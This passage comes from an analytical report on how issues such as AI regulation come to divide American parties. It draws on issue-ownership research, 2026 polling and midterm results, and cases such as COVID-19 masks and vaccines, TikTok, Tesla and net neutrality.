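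Carsey and Layman (2006), in *Changing Sides or Changing Minds?*, turn this into a general rule. They predict that among people who know the parties differ on an issue, those who care about it will change party and those who don't will change their opinion. The results only partly support this. Highton and Kam report the estimates, in standard deviations, for people who cared about an issue and knew where the parties stood. On government services, party's effect on opinion was 0.39 and opinion's effect on party was 0.11. The two effects were nearly equal on aid to African Americans (0.16 and 0.14) and on abortion (0.08 and 0.06). Caring about an issue seems to make switching parties possible, but not the usual response.

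Highton and Kam's own study is the most serious challenge to the view that party usually comes first. They used a panel of 795 people who had been in their last year of high school in 1965, and analyzed interviews from 1973, 1982 and 1997. One version of their model, leaving out constants and random error, amounts to two equations:

Opinion now = *a* × earlier opinion + *b* × earlier party

Party now = *c* × earlier party + *d* × earlier opinion

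From 1973 to 1982, the effect of party on later opinion was 0.11 and the effect of opinion on later party was about zero, so people were following their party. From 1982 to 1997, the effect of party on later opinion was no longer distinguishable from zero and the effect of opinion on later party was 0.20, so the same people were now changing party to fit their opinions.

Highton and Kam suggest that issues became more important to people as the parties moved further apart in the 1980s and 1990s. In national surveys, the average number of issue-related reasons people gave for liking or disliking the parties rose from just under two in 1972 to almost three in 2000. However, their panel covers only one generation, and its later interval was six years longer than the earlier one, which gave people more time to change party.

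Levendusky's 1990s panel falls within that later period, so the two studies don't differ simply because they cover different decades. The length of time each study covers may explain more of the difference. Few people leave a party within two years, and an opinion on one policy is easier to change, but over fifteen years people whose general outlook no longer fits their party may gradually leave it. Highton and Kam measured that outlook by combining many questions about race, economics and culture, whereas a rule on a new technology is a single policy on which few voters start with a firm view. Most voters who come to disagree with their party on such a rule will probably change their minds about the rule first.

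## How a party comes to own an issue, and who is trusted on AI

An issue can also become tied to a party without party sorting. Voters who agree on a goal may still trust one party more than the other to reach it, so a party could come to own AI safety even if its opponents never rejected the goal.

### What it means to own an issue

The British scholars Ian Budge and Dennis Farlie introduced the concept of issue ownership in 1983, and John Petrocik's 1996 article on American presidential elections popularized it in the United States. Petrocik held that a party's advantage on an issue can be lasting or short-term, and he compared the short-term kind to a lease. If unemployment rises under a left-wing government, for example, voters may trust the opposition more on jobs for a while, even though they normally trust the left more.

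*What Is Issue Ownership and How Should We Measure It?* (Stubager, 2018) defines ownership more narrowly, as a voter's perception that one party is, over the long term, the most competent at delivering the results people want on an issue. By that standard, leading on AI in a few months of polling is not enough for a party to own the issue.

Researchers also separate competence from association, which is the link between a party and an issue in voters' minds. Walgrave and Soontjens (2019) study association in *How voters form associative issue ownership perceptions*. A voter may think of the Green Party whenever someone mentions the environment and still not want it to run energy policy. A party can build an association by talking about an issue constantly, but competence also requires voters to believe that the party would get results.

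Pollsters usually ask about competence, with some version of "which party would do a better job handling this issue?" Stubager tested that question with experiments inside a nationally representative survey, concluded that it is not a valid measure of ownership, and recommends replacing it. In a question-wording experiment in Belgium and Denmark, the party people already preferred influenced their answers about competence more than their answers about which party they associated with an issue. Some people who tell a pollster that Democrats would handle AI better may therefore mean little more than that they like Democrats.

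*What Are the Sources of Political Parties' Issue Ownership?* (Stubager and Slothuus, 2012) found that party loyalty was only one of four things that each had a separate effect on which party voters considered competent on an issue. The others were voters' opinions on the issue, how they thought conditions had changed, and which social groups they thought a party represented. The last could matter for AI and jobs, where voters might trust a party known for defending workers before it had proposed anything.

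### What owners do in office

In *Partisan Priorities* (2013), Patrick Egan uses thousands of survey questions from four decades to study how parties earn these reputations. He limits the concept of ownership to *consensus issues*, roughly the valence issues that most Americans consider the federal government's responsibility. Ownership makes less sense for abortion or guns, because no position on them improves a party's image with everyone.

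A widely shared goal can go decades without either party owning it, as lower taxes did. Gallup began asking Americans about their federal income tax in 1947, and a majority nearly always called it too high. But until the 1970s, Republicans cared more about balancing the budget than about cutting taxes. That changed as anti-tax activists gained influence in the party. In 1978, Californians voted to limit property taxes, and on the same day an anti-tax activist defeated a liberal Republican senator in New Jersey's primary. Republicans in Congress were already rallying around a bill to cut tax rates by about 30%, and in 1981 it became the centerpiece of President Reagan's tax cuts. Since then, voters have consistently rated Republicans as better on taxes.

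Egan tests three explanations for such reputations. Voters might prefer the owner's policies, the owner might get better results, or the owner might give the issue higher priority. He rejects the first two. The typical voter was more likely to agree with Republicans on jobs and with Democrats on foreign policy, although Democrats owned jobs and Republicans owned foreign policy. National conditions did not detectably improve on an issue when its owner held power, and most people don't follow statistics on those conditions closely enough to assign credit correctly.

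The evidence supports the third explanation. Both party leaders and ordinary supporters rank their party's own issues as more important than other issues. *How Issue Ownership Distorts American Politics* (Egan 2013) shows that a party also passes more major laws and spends more federal money on its own issues when it governs. So when voters name the party that would "handle" an issue better, they seem to be naming the one that would put the most effort into it.

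Party activists are especially rigid on the issues their party owns, so lawmakers who depend on them respond less to changes in public opinion on those issues than on others. If AI safety followed the same pattern, a party that owned it would pass more AI laws, but the laws would not necessarily work better or match what most people wanted.

A party's reputation on an issue is also hard to take away. Republicans kept their advantage on taxes even after President Clinton, a Democrat, cut taxes for families with children and for the working poor in the 1990s. Democrats likewise kept their advantage on health care after President George W. Bush, a Republican, added prescription drugs to Medicare in 2003. When Egan wrote, the parties still owned mostly the same issues as in the 1970s. The first party to build a reputation on AI could therefore keep it for a long time.

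### Why the owner talks and the rival changes the subject

An owner gains when more people vote on its issue, even if nobody changes their opinion of either party. Roughly, the gain in its national lead is

gain = share of voters who decide on the issue × the owner's lead among them

Suppose 10% of voters choose a party based on one issue, and they favor the party that owns it by 60% to 40%. That party's national lead is then 2 points larger than if those voters had split evenly. If 20% of voters choose this way, the gain is 4 points.

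The rival party can respond in three ways. It can ignore the issue, which keeps the number of voters who care about it small unless events or news coverage draw attention to it. It can reframe the issue, for instance by turning a debate about AI safety into one about competition with China, where it may have the better reputation. Or it can contest the issue by adopting the same goal and promising to do more to achieve it.

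Contesting an issue the other party owns is risky because it draws attention to an issue on which the contesting party is still behind. Political scientists call this trespassing, and they disagree about whether it hurts candidates or helps them win over moderates. Egan also describes mixed evidence on whether parties avoid each other's issues, since candidates often talk about whatever voters care about most. If voters were alarmed enough about AI, both parties would have to address it.

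It is also hard to tell how much ownership affects elections. Egan (2013), in his *Conclusion*, finds that ownership is related to presidential results, but either could be causing the other. Voters may choose the party that owns the issues they already consider urgent, or they may come to see issues as urgent because the winning party talked about them so much.

### How a shared goal becomes a party label

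Most research on party cues concerns parties that take opposite sides. Issue ownership could also divide voters when both parties share a goal but only one talks about it.

Banda (2016) argues in *Issue Ownership, Issue Positions, and Candidate Assessment* that when a candidate talks about an issue one party owns, voters associate the candidate with that party and may adjust their view of the candidate's ideology to match. Banda expects voters to ignore this cue when the candidate also takes a position they recognize as belonging to a party, because a position is easier to interpret.

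If Democrats came to own AI safety, a Republican senator who warned about losing control of AI might sound a little like a Democrat. Tying the warning to a familiar Republican position, such as protecting the military from foreign AI systems, should reduce the problem. Otherwise, Republican voters might start to treat the warning as a Democratic signal, and other Republican politicians would have a reason to avoid the subject. The partisan gap could then grow even if no leader spoke in favor of unsafe AI.

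That last step is a prediction from research on cues, and nobody has demonstrated it for AI. Party labels alone did not drive voters away from policies in Nicholson's experiments, so a mere association with the other party may have little effect.

### Which party voters trusted on AI in 2026

For much of 2026, voters preferred neither party on AI. NBC News surveyed 1,000 registered voters between February 27 and March 3 and found that they trusted neither party to handle the issue adequately (The Washington Times, 2026). Voters in a Fox News poll were closely divided over which party would handle AI better. In July, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy. On crime, 43% agreed with Republicans and 29% with Democrats, so at most 28% agreed with neither.

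In September, polls began to differ on which party had the advantage on AI. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported a small Republican lead in a New York Times/Siena poll. Within two weeks, three other pollsters had Democrats ahead. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* describes the Democratic advantage as "significant", but its summary doesn't give the parties' figures. *Democrats audition the AI backlash for 2028* (Mills and Curi, 2026) reports a Democratic lead among likely voters in an Economist/YouGov (2026) poll. Quinnipiac University's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) gives Democrats a 13-point lead.

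| Poll | Date in September 2026 | Sample | What voters judged | Result | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times/Siena | Published 15th | Voters | Which party they trust more to handle AI | Republicans 42%, Democrats 40% | Larger than the lead |
| Rasmussen Reports | 16th–17th and 20th | 1,074 likely voters | Which party has the advantage on AI | Democrats ahead | ±3 points |
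| The Economist/YouGov | 18th–21st | 1,401 registered voters | Which party they trust more to respond to AI | Democrats ahead | – |
| Quinnipiac University | Published 29th | Registered voters | Which party can do a better job handling AI | Democrats 42%, Republicans 29% | – |

The descriptions of what voters judged are paraphrases, since pollsters word their questions differently.

Chance probably does not explain the whole disagreement. Pollsters usually give the margin of error for a single percentage, but the margin for a lead is nearly twice as large. If *a* and *b* are the two parties' shares and *n* is the number of people in a simple random sample, the margin for the lead is about

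1.96 × √[(*a* + *b* − (*a* − *b*)²) / *n*]

With 1,000 people, the margin of error on the lead is 5.6 points for the New York Times/Siena result and 5.2 for Quinnipiac's. The Republican lead of 2 points could easily be due to chance. But the two polls' leads differ by 15 points, which is more than the margin of error of about 8 points for that difference.

Opinion may have changed between the polls. The New York Times/Siena poll came out in the same week that Trump posted online attacks on "doomers", people who warn of catastrophe from AI, so most or all of its interviews took place before his posts. The other pollsters published their results afterward. Trump's posts may have somewhat reduced trust in Republicans among people worried about AI, though no pollster asked the same question before and after them.

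The wording may also matter. A party can "handle" AI by helping the industry grow or by restraining it, while "respond to" suggests more strongly that AI is a problem. If voters see Republicans as the party of growth and Democrats as the party of restraint, Democrats should do better on the "respond to" wording.

The Democratic share was almost the same in the New York Times/Siena and Quinnipiac polls, at 40% and 42%. In Quinnipiac's, the Republican share was 13 points lower and the share choosing neither party was 11 points higher. The main uncertainty is therefore how many people trusted Republicans on AI. Some respondents may have chosen Republicans in the Times/Siena poll only because they felt they had to pick a party.

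Democrats' lead in the Quinnipiac poll may also have little to do with AI. Voters preferred a Democratic House to a Republican one by 12 points (51% to 39%), so Democrats did about as well on AI as they did in general. Their lead on health care, an issue they have owned for decades, was 24 points. More people named neither party on AI than on any other issue, 29% compared with 9% on immigration.

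Republicans did unusually well on AI compared with other issues in the New York Times/Siena poll. The parties were level on AI, while Democrats led by 7 to 10 points on the economy, the cost of living, immigration and the deficit. Views on AI differed widely by age, with Republicans leading by 15 points among people aged 45 to 64 and trailing by 32 points among those under 30.

Democrats were probably somewhat ahead on AI by the end of September, though the lead was large only in some polls. They also led that month on the economy and immigration, two issues that had recently favored Republicans, which suggests that many voters were unhappy with the party in power. If that unhappiness explains the lead on AI, the lead could disappear once Democrats governed.

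### How Democrats tried to claim the issue

Democrats who might run for president in 2028 were talking about technology much more by the fall of 2026. Upswing, a research group, counted how often 21 of them, including Gavin Newsom, Kamala Harris and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, mentioned it between January 1 and October 15. According to Mills and Curi, the count covered nearly 30,000 posts on X from 38 accounts and 3,868 press releases from the 16 who held office. Mentions nearly quadrupled on X and nearly tripled in press releases over the period. Technology became the second most common topic in the releases, after jobs and the economy.

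These figures are better evidence of an attempt to build an association than of success. Upswing counted mentions of "tech", and those in press releases focused most on data centers and on banning phones in schools. A politician can talk often about both without mentioning the loss of human control over AI. The count also covered only Democrats, so it cannot show whether they talked about technology more than Republicans did. Upswing did the work for Reset Tech, a nonprofit that campaigns for technology regulation. Reset Tech's US director, Rishi Bharwani, said Democrats were "taking a meaningful advantage" on an issue that had once been open to either party.

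Democrats had also begun to act on the issue. New York was the only state to have passed a moratorium on data centers by the end of October, and House Democrats had drafted a resolution against government bailouts for AI companies. But Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, was among the most vocal supporters of state AI regulation, which makes it harder for Democrats to present regulation as their own cause.

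On October 29, five days before the election, Curi (2026) reported in *Dems to test AI backlash in key House races* on a $4 million ad campaign by the Democratic group Tomorrow Together to attack four House Republicans in competitive districts in Wisconsin, Arizona, Pennsylvania and Michigan. All four had voted in May 2025 for a budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years.

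The Senate had removed that provision by 99 votes to 1, and its main sponsor, the Republican Ted Cruz, voted to remove it. The ads were an attempt to make a partisan issue of a provision that almost every senator had rejected. They had some basis, since the four Republicans had voted for the bill. But voters who saw only the ads would not learn that nearly every Republican senator had later opposed the provision.

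Tomorrow Together had commissioned Workbench Strategy to survey voters in the four districts. They trusted Democrats over Republicans to hold AI executives accountable, by 7 to 10 points, and worried more about attempts to block state AI laws than about data centers. Holding executives accountable is a narrower task than handling AI, and probably favors Democrats more. Voters who want a company punished may still prefer Republicans to write the rules for the technology.

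Curi calls the campaign a test of whether worry about AI could change votes, but it was a weak one. The group chose the districts because they were competitive, and Democrats were gaining support nationally for other reasons, so a Democratic victory in one district would not show that the ads had worked. A better test would have run the ads in randomly chosen areas and compared the results with those in similar areas that did not see them.

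### How much AI mattered in the midterms

Only 1% of respondents named AI as what drove their vote, fewer than named any other option, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Adam Mills, 2026) reports. The post-election finding came from Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal. Even if those voters had favored Democrats by the 13 points in Quinnipiac's poll, they would have added only 0.13 points to the Democrats' national lead.

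In the Workbench surveys, by contrast, majorities in all four districts had said that candidates' positions on AI mattered to their vote. The two results are compatible because people can easily say that an issue matters without ranking it above everything else as the main reason for their vote. The 1% may still understate AI's influence, because someone who feared losing a job to AI could have answered "the economy". Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, said voters were angry less about any specific thing AI had done than about a world changing too fast for them to control.

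Opponents of development won 40 of 41 local ballot contests on data centers. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centers or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped developers build. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, saw little difference between Democrats and Republicans in the areas that voted for restrictions. Voters can therefore care a great deal about a local AI question without connecting it to a party or letting it decide their vote for Congress.

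Buchanan's respondents also included AI companies and data centers, along with health insurers and drug companies, among the industries Democrats should crack down on after the election. If Egan is right, Democrats would build a more lasting reputation by passing AI laws than by running more ads. It was unclear what those laws would contain. Asked how policymakers could answer workers' fears about AI, Mamo said he did not think "we have a robust policy response set of answers yet".

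## Which earlier technology issues split by party and which did not

Few Americans firmly connected AI with either party in 2026. The same was once true of several other technologies, some of which later divided the parties while others did not. Wearing masks against COVID-19 divided them within four months, but genetically modified food has been on sale for some thirty years without becoming partisan. Climate change is the best-known split, but because it developed over decades, it is harder to tell whether leaders or voters moved first than in faster cases.

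### COVID-19 measures

Democrats and Republicans initially held similar views on how to respond to COVID-19. In March 2020, about a week after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic, 89% of Democrats and 84% of Republicans approved of canceling large gatherings, as Baxter-King, Coppock and colleagues (2025) report in *Endorsements vs. information*. By fall, only about half of Republicans still supported travel limits, while Democratic support remained higher.

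Democrats and Republicans disagreed about how dangerous COVID-19 was from early in the pandemic. In a Pew survey from March 10 to 16, 2020, described in ABC7 Chicago's *Democrats more worried than Republicans about virus, but all concerned*, 59% of Democrats and 33% of Republicans called it a major threat to public health. By July the figures were 85% and 46%, according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans remain far less likely than Democrats to view COVID-19* (2020). Both parties had become more worried, but the gap between them had grown from 26 points to 39. Local deaths don't explain the gap. Democrats in the counties with the fewest deaths were more likely than Republicans in the counties with the most to see a major threat to their own health (46% against 32%).

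During the COVID-19 pandemic, Democrats and Republicans diverged faster in their behavior than in their fear of the virus. Axios' *The president's pandemic cues* (2020) reports that the share of Democrats who wore a mask all the time outside the home was 14 points higher than the share of Republicans in April and 41 points higher in late July, even though mask use had risen in both parties.

American leaders disagreed about COVID-19 from early on. Trump tended to play down the threat, and Democrats in Congress talked about public health while Republicans talked more about China and businesses. This disagreement was not inevitable. *A Rare Moment of Cross-Partisan Consensus* examined 1,260 tweets about COVID-19 by members of Canada's three main national parties, from January to late March 2020. All three parties urged distancing and handwashing, and none of the tweets suggested that people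 were worrying too much.

A partisan gap that widens while leaders disagree could still have another cause, such as Republicans living in places with fewer infections. Dickson and Hobolt (2024), in *Elite Cues and Noncompliance*, isolated one cue. On April 17, 2020, Trump posted "LIBERATE MICHIGAN" on Twitter, then the same for Minnesota and Virginia. All three states had stay-at-home orders. The messages came as a surprise because a day earlier his administration had issued guidelines that left the pace of reopening to governors.

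Dickson and Hobolt used location data from Meta and Google to compare counties in the three states with counties elsewhere under similar orders. In Republican-majority counties, people moved around more and fewer stayed home. They detected no change in Democratic-majority counties. The difference in movement peaked after four days and disappeared within a week. The effect may have spread rather than faded, because Dickson and Hobolt found signs that people in Republican counties in other states had also started moving around more.

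Trump could also narrow the partisan gap. After repeatedly saying he would not wear a mask, he called masks a good idea in a television interview on July 1, 2020. *When Political Pivots Shift Behaviors but Not Beliefs* (Konechni, 2026) used a panel survey that ran roughly every two weeks. *Trump's 2020 pivot on face masks changed Republican behavior* (Petrova, 2026) found a five-point rise in the chance that a Republican had worn a mask in the past seven days and no change among Democrats. This closed about 40% of the gap, which implies that the gap had been around 12 points.

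This can be consistent with the 41-point gap that Axios reported later the same month, because the two surveys measured different things. A Republican who began wearing a mask to the supermarket once a week would narrow Konechni's gap but not the gap in constant mask-wearing. Republicans did not come to believe that masks worked better. Konechni relied on what people said they did, so loyalty to Trump may have led some to say they wore a mask when they did not. But the rise was larger where cases were surging, which suggests that at least part of it was real.

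### COVID-19 vaccines

The partisan split over Covid-19 vaccines is harder to explain by party cues, because the first Republican cues were favorable. *Partisan Differences in Legislators' Discussion of Vaccination on Twitter* analyzed 14,519 tweets that state and federal legislators posted between February and December 2020. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to write about the vaccine's successful development, with words such as "record time" and "innovation", and to praise Operation Warp Speed, the Trump administration's program to speed up vaccine development. Yet Baxter-King and colleagues found that by the spring of 2021, 79% of unvaccinated Democrats and only 45% of unvaccinated Republicans said they were likely to get a dose.

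One change was that, from January 2021, the president urging Americans to get vaccinated was a Democrat. Many Republican politicians also objected to requiring vaccination, and voters may not have separated that objection from doubts about the vaccine itself.

Experiments from the period show that people's willingness to take a Covid-19 vaccine depended on who endorsed it. In October 2020, before any vaccine was available, Baxter-King and colleagues asked 14,946 people whether they would take a safe and free one. With no endorser named, about two-thirds said yes. Trump's endorsement lowered that figure by 9 points on average, because it put off Democrats and attracted only strong Republicans. An endorsement from Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease scientist, raised it by 5.5 points, with no clear difference between the parties. When the question named both men, Fauci's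 endorsement offset the drop caused by Trump's.

*A test of vaccine endorsement by political in- versus out-group sources* likewise found that Trump's support made Republicans more willing to get vaccinated and Democrats less willing. The pattern extends beyond Trump and the United States. *Politicians Polarize and Experts Depolarize Public Support for COVID-19 Management Policies* (Flores, Cole and colleagues, 2022) found the effect described in its title through experiments in seven countries.

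By April 2021, endorsements of the vaccine had mostly stopped helping. Among people who were still unvaccinated, an endorsement from Biden lowered willingness to get the vaccine by about 10 points and one from Obama lowered it by 11, among Democrats as well as Republicans. After holding out for months, these people may have distrusted anyone promoting the vaccine. Official guidance did better in the same project. In June 2021, telling people that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended masks only for the unvaccinated raised support for that rule by 6 points, about equally in both parties. In a similar test in September, stricter guidance raised support by 1.5 points.

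A Republican endorsement may still have had some effect outside surveys. For *Counter-stereotypical messaging and partisan cues* (2023), Larsen, Ryan and colleagues spent $100,000 in October 2021 on YouTube ads that showed Trump recommending the vaccine on Fox News. They estimated that the ads led to 103 more vaccinations in the average county that received them, or about 104,000 in total, at roughly a dollar each. But if the ads had done nothing, an increase this large would still appear by chance about one time in ten. *Can targeted messages reduce COVID-19 vaccination hesitancy?* tested endorsements on unvaccinated people in April 2021 and found only weak evidence that Trump's helped. By then, half of American adults had already had a dose, and months of political argument had hardened the views of many of the rest.

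*Explaining Partisan Polarization in Vaccine Attitudes*, a survey experiment from August 2026, suggests that Republicans were not simply more receptive than Democrats to false claims about vaccines. Participants read accurate information about a new vaccine, misinformation, or misinformation followed by a correction from either Democratic or Republican leaders. The misinformation made people in both parties see the vaccine as more harmful, with no significant difference between the parties. A correction reduced the perceived harm only when it came from the reader's own party, and this was equally true of Democrats and Republicans.

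Two equally credulous groups can therefore end up with very different beliefs about a false claim if only one hears its own leaders correct it. The result also fits the success of Fauci and the CDC in 2020 and 2021, since neither spoke for a party when giving advice, though advisers can lose that advantage.

Democrats' and Republicans' trust in the CDC converged after Trump returned to office and Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, became health secretary. KFF, a health research organization, found that 88% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans trusted the agency's vaccine information in 2023. The figures were 70% and 51% in 2025, and 55% and 43% by January 2026 (KFF, 2026). The gap shrank from 48 points to 12, mostly because Democrats lost trust. Republicans' trust rose briefly, but most of that gain had disappeared by 2026.

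Views of the vaccines did not converge in the same way. KFF reported that, in the same month, 79% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans were confident that the COVID-19 vaccine was safe. The gap was 30 points for the flu vaccine and 24 for the hepatitis B vaccine. Republicans had also become more doubtful about the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, which is more than fifty years old. In 2016, 91% of them thought its benefits outweighed its risks. In a later survey, covered in CIDRAP's *Surveys find strong confidence in childhood vaccines but deepening partisan divides*, 78% thought so, compared with 92% of Democrats.

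### TikTok and Tesla

TikTok is the clearest case of a leader changing sides. In 2020 Trump's administration tried to ban the Chinese-owned video app, arguing that China could use its data to track and blackmail Americans. Good Authority's *A lot of Democrats might agree with Trump about TikTok* recounts that by January 2025 Trump was taking credit for rescuing the app after a law passed under Biden had briefly shut it down.

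Republican support for a TikTok ban fell from 60% in March 2023 to 39% in early 2025, according to The Hill's *Support for TikTok ban plunged over past 2 years*. Trump can't be responsible for the whole decline, because he did not come out against a ban until March 2024, and support had already dropped to 50% by the fall of 2023, according to Fox Business' *New poll shows dramatic drop in support for banning TikTok*. Support among Democrats also fell in 2023.

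The second half of the decline is better evidence because it occurred among Republicans and not Democrats. From the fall of 2023 to early 2025, Republican support for a ban fell by 11 points, while Democratic support barely changed, from 29% to 30% (the last figure is from Pew Research Center's *Fewer Americans now support TikTok ban*, 2025). Trump's reversal is the obvious candidate for the cause. The gap between the parties narrowed from 21 points to 9. Republicans also became less likely to see TikTok as a threat to national security (from 70% in May 2023 to 54%), so their view of the threat changed as well as their view of a ban.

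Party was not the main division over banning TikTok. In a 2025 survey, 45% of people who didn't use the app supported a ban, compared with 12% of those who did.

Republicans and Democrats differed again over the Trump administration's deal to move TikTok to American control. In September 2025, 78% of Republicans and 46% of Democrats favored the deal, according to Napolitan News Service (2025). The law Biden had signed also required a sale, so many Democrats were probably reacting to whose deal it was, though some may have objected to the buyers. The transfer became final in January 2026 and left the Chinese parent company with a 19.9% stake, according to Change Research's *Where Americans Stand on Social Media Regulation* (2026).

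The partisan cue about Tesla, the largest American maker of electric cars, came from its chief executive, Elon Musk. Democrats had been the more enthusiastic buyers of electric cars, but Musk moved toward the Republicans after buying Twitter in October 2022. He endorsed Trump in July 2024 and led the administration's cost-cutting effort in early 2025. Economists at Yale estimated that Musk's politics reduced Tesla's American sales by at least a million cars between October 2022 and April 2025, and raised other makers' sales of electric and hybrid cars by about a fifth. Many buyers had turned against the brand but still wanted the technology.

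Partisan feelings about a company can be short-lived. Endres, Panagopoulos and Green (2020) followed weekly ratings of companies that Trump had criticized on Twitter. Democrats and Republicans had rated these companies similarly before the criticism, which immediately drove their ratings apart. The effect usually subsided after a few months. Apple, which prominent Democrats had criticized at the same time, was an exception to this pattern. Unlike these companies, Musk kept supplying new cues for years.

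### Food, nanotechnology and net neutrality

Genetically modified food did not split the parties, although it had much of what a partisan fight seems to need, including large corporations, anxious consumers and scientists who considered the product safe. In 2016, about four in ten people in each party thought such food was worse for health than other food. When Congress passed a national labeling standard that year, members of both parties voted on each side. Labeling did not become a partisan dispute even though the law preempted state rules, most notably Vermont's.

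Nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of molecules, shows that people can be ready to divide over a technology without anything ever prompting them to. Dan Kahan of Yale Law School and his colleagues studied reactions to it in *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2008). According to Pew Charitable Trusts (2009), about 80% of their participants had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology, yet 90% were willing to say whether its risks outweighed its benefits. Most evidently relied on a quick emotional reaction.

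Polls had found that people who knew more about nanotechnology liked it more, and many commentators expected support to grow as the public learned about it. The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Nanotechnology* (2008) describes an experiment that tested this on 1,850 Americans. One group received no information, and another read a balanced account of risks and benefits. The balanced account did not raise support overall. People with pro-commerce values tended to conclude that the benefits outweighed the risks, while people with egalitarian or communitarian values, who were inclined to blame industry for inequality and pollution, tended to conclude the opposite.

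People who already liked technology and business were the first to learn about nanotechnology, which at least partly explains why the well-informed people in earlier polls were mostly enthusiasts. When other people received the same information, it confirmed their suspicions.

These cultural outlooks overlap with party, so a politician could probably have turned nanotechnology into a partisan issue, but none seriously tried. Congress funded research on it with bipartisan support in 2003, and few voters heard a Democrat and a Republican disagree about it.

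Officials disagreed for a decade over net neutrality, the rules that stop internet providers from blocking, slowing or charging extra for particular websites. The Federal Communications Commission adopted strong rules in 2015, repealed them in 2017 and restored them in 2024, each time in a 3–2 party-line vote. Yet in a University of Maryland survey in December 2017, 89% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans opposed the repeal that Republican commissioners were about to carry out.

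Participants in that survey read a briefing and arguments from both sides before answering, so a question that named Trump and came without a briefing or arguments might have shown a wider gap. Still, three-quarters of Republicans opposed the position of their own party's officials, and it is hard to imagine that happening on masks a few years later. Few people hear about votes at a regulatory agency, so most voters never "received" the message, in Zaller's terms.

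### What separates the cases

| Issue | First clear cue | Did both parties give cues? | When a gap appeared | Size of the gap | Did it reverse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 masks | Trump, who said he would not wear one | Yes | Within weeks | 14 points in April 2020, 41 in late July | Partly, after Trump endorsed masks |
| COVID-19 vaccines | Republican praise for their development | Yes | By spring 2021 | 34 points among the unvaccinated in 2021; 51 on safety in 2026 | No |
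| TikTok ban | Trump, in favor, in 2020 | Yes, at first mostly in favor | By 2023 | Republicans 21 points higher in late 2023, 9 in early 2025 | It shrank after Trump changed sides |
| Tesla | Musk | Democrats mostly reacted to Musk | Between 2022 and 2025 | No comparable poll | Unclear |
| Genetically modified food | None from a party | No | Never | About zero in 2016 | – |
| Nanotechnology | None from a party | No | Never | Divided by cultural outlook, not by party | – |
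| Net neutrality | Federal regulators | Yes | Small in 2017 | 14 points, with both parties opposed to repeal | – |

The outcomes in this list are already known, which makes it easy to find conditions that fit them. With seven cases and half a dozen possible explanations, some would match by luck. The list also can't show how often new technologies become partisan, because it leaves out the many that never became political issues. At most, it can rule out explanations that are too simple.

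Disagreement between officials does not by itself divide voters by party, as net neutrality shows. Voters have to hear about the disagreement, as they did every day with masks. But voters can also divide by party when leaders mostly agree. In 2023, Republicans were much more likely than Democrats to support a TikTok ban, even though leaders of both parties were pressing for action. Existing attitudes toward China may explain some of that gap. Among supporters of a ban in 2025, 81% of Republicans and 68% of Democrats cited Chinese ownership as a major reason.

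A conflict with people's existing values is also not enough to divide the parties, since nanotechnology posed such a conflict and did not divide them. Nor does a conflict seem to be necessary. Nearly all Republicans approved of the measles vaccine in 2016, and a fifth of them later did not, although conservatism had not changed in between.

Issues may split by party faster when they involve a personal choice that others can see, such as wearing a mask or buying a Tesla. Food does not fit this pattern, although people choose it every day and often in company. A personal stake can also weaken the influence of party, as it seems to have done for people who used TikTok.

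The issues that split quickly all involved a figure, usually Trump, whom one side admired and the other disliked. The presence of such a figure is probably the best single predictor on the list, but the COVID-19 vaccines show its limits. Trump's government paid for their development and he later recommended them, yet most Republicans in 2026 still lacked confidence that they were safe. In Macy and colleagues' online survey, the earliest answers largely decided which side each party took, but with the vaccines, later cues overrode the first ones.

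A leader's reversal seems to change voters' opinions most when those opinions were mainly judgments of that leader or of whoever was in charge. Trust in the CDC shifted when the government changed, and Republican support for a TikTok ban fell when Trump stopped supporting one. But people who had refused a vaccine for a year had made a decision about their own bodies and defended it to their families, so a new statement from a politician gave them little reason to admit a mistake.

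A fairer test would use an issue whose outcome nobody knows yet, such as a ban on social media for children under 16. In a survey from May and June 2026, Pew Research Center's *Across demographic and partisan groups, support for an under-16 social media ban* (2026) found 56% of adults in favor and 21% opposed, with more support than opposition in both parties. If divisive leaders matter as much as the earlier cases suggest, that agreement should survive much expert argument and quiet disagreement in Congress, but start to weaken within months if someone like Trump or Musk makes the ban a personal cause.

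## What politicians have signalled on AI and how opinion has moved

Trump has made some AI questions a personal cause, but his statements have been inconsistent and other Republicans have openly disagreed with him. Democratic officials have agreed more about protecting state laws than about what the federal government should do. Voters have therefore heard clear party cues on a few AI questions and conflicting cues on most others.

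### Before the parties took sides

State legislatures introduced nearly 150 AI bills between 2019 and 2022. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, surveyed 129 legislators from 44 states near the end of that period and examined the debates over laws passed in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. They found broad support in both parties, even for regulation. Legislators had no party position to follow, and many deferred to academics whom neither party distrusted.

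Sponsors could also choose which existing policy area to place a bill in, a tactic that Jacobson and colleagues call "subsystem shopping". For example, a sponsor worried about biased algorithms could write a bill about insurance pricing rather than criminal justice, where the parties already disagreed.

The study probably overstates how much the parties agreed. Only about 2% of invited legislators answered the survey, and the case studies covered only bills with enough agreement to become law. Jacobson and colleagues also think cooperation became harder later, as lobbyists coordinated better and lawmakers moved from mild measures to stronger ones.

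Local officials' support for regulating AI rose in the same period, from 56% in 2022 to 74% in 2023. Among Republican officials it rose from 43% to 68%. The share of all local officials who expected AI's overall impact to be negative rose from 35% to 55%. Republican officials' support grew while a Democrat was president, so it did not depend on their own party holding the White House.

### The fight over state laws

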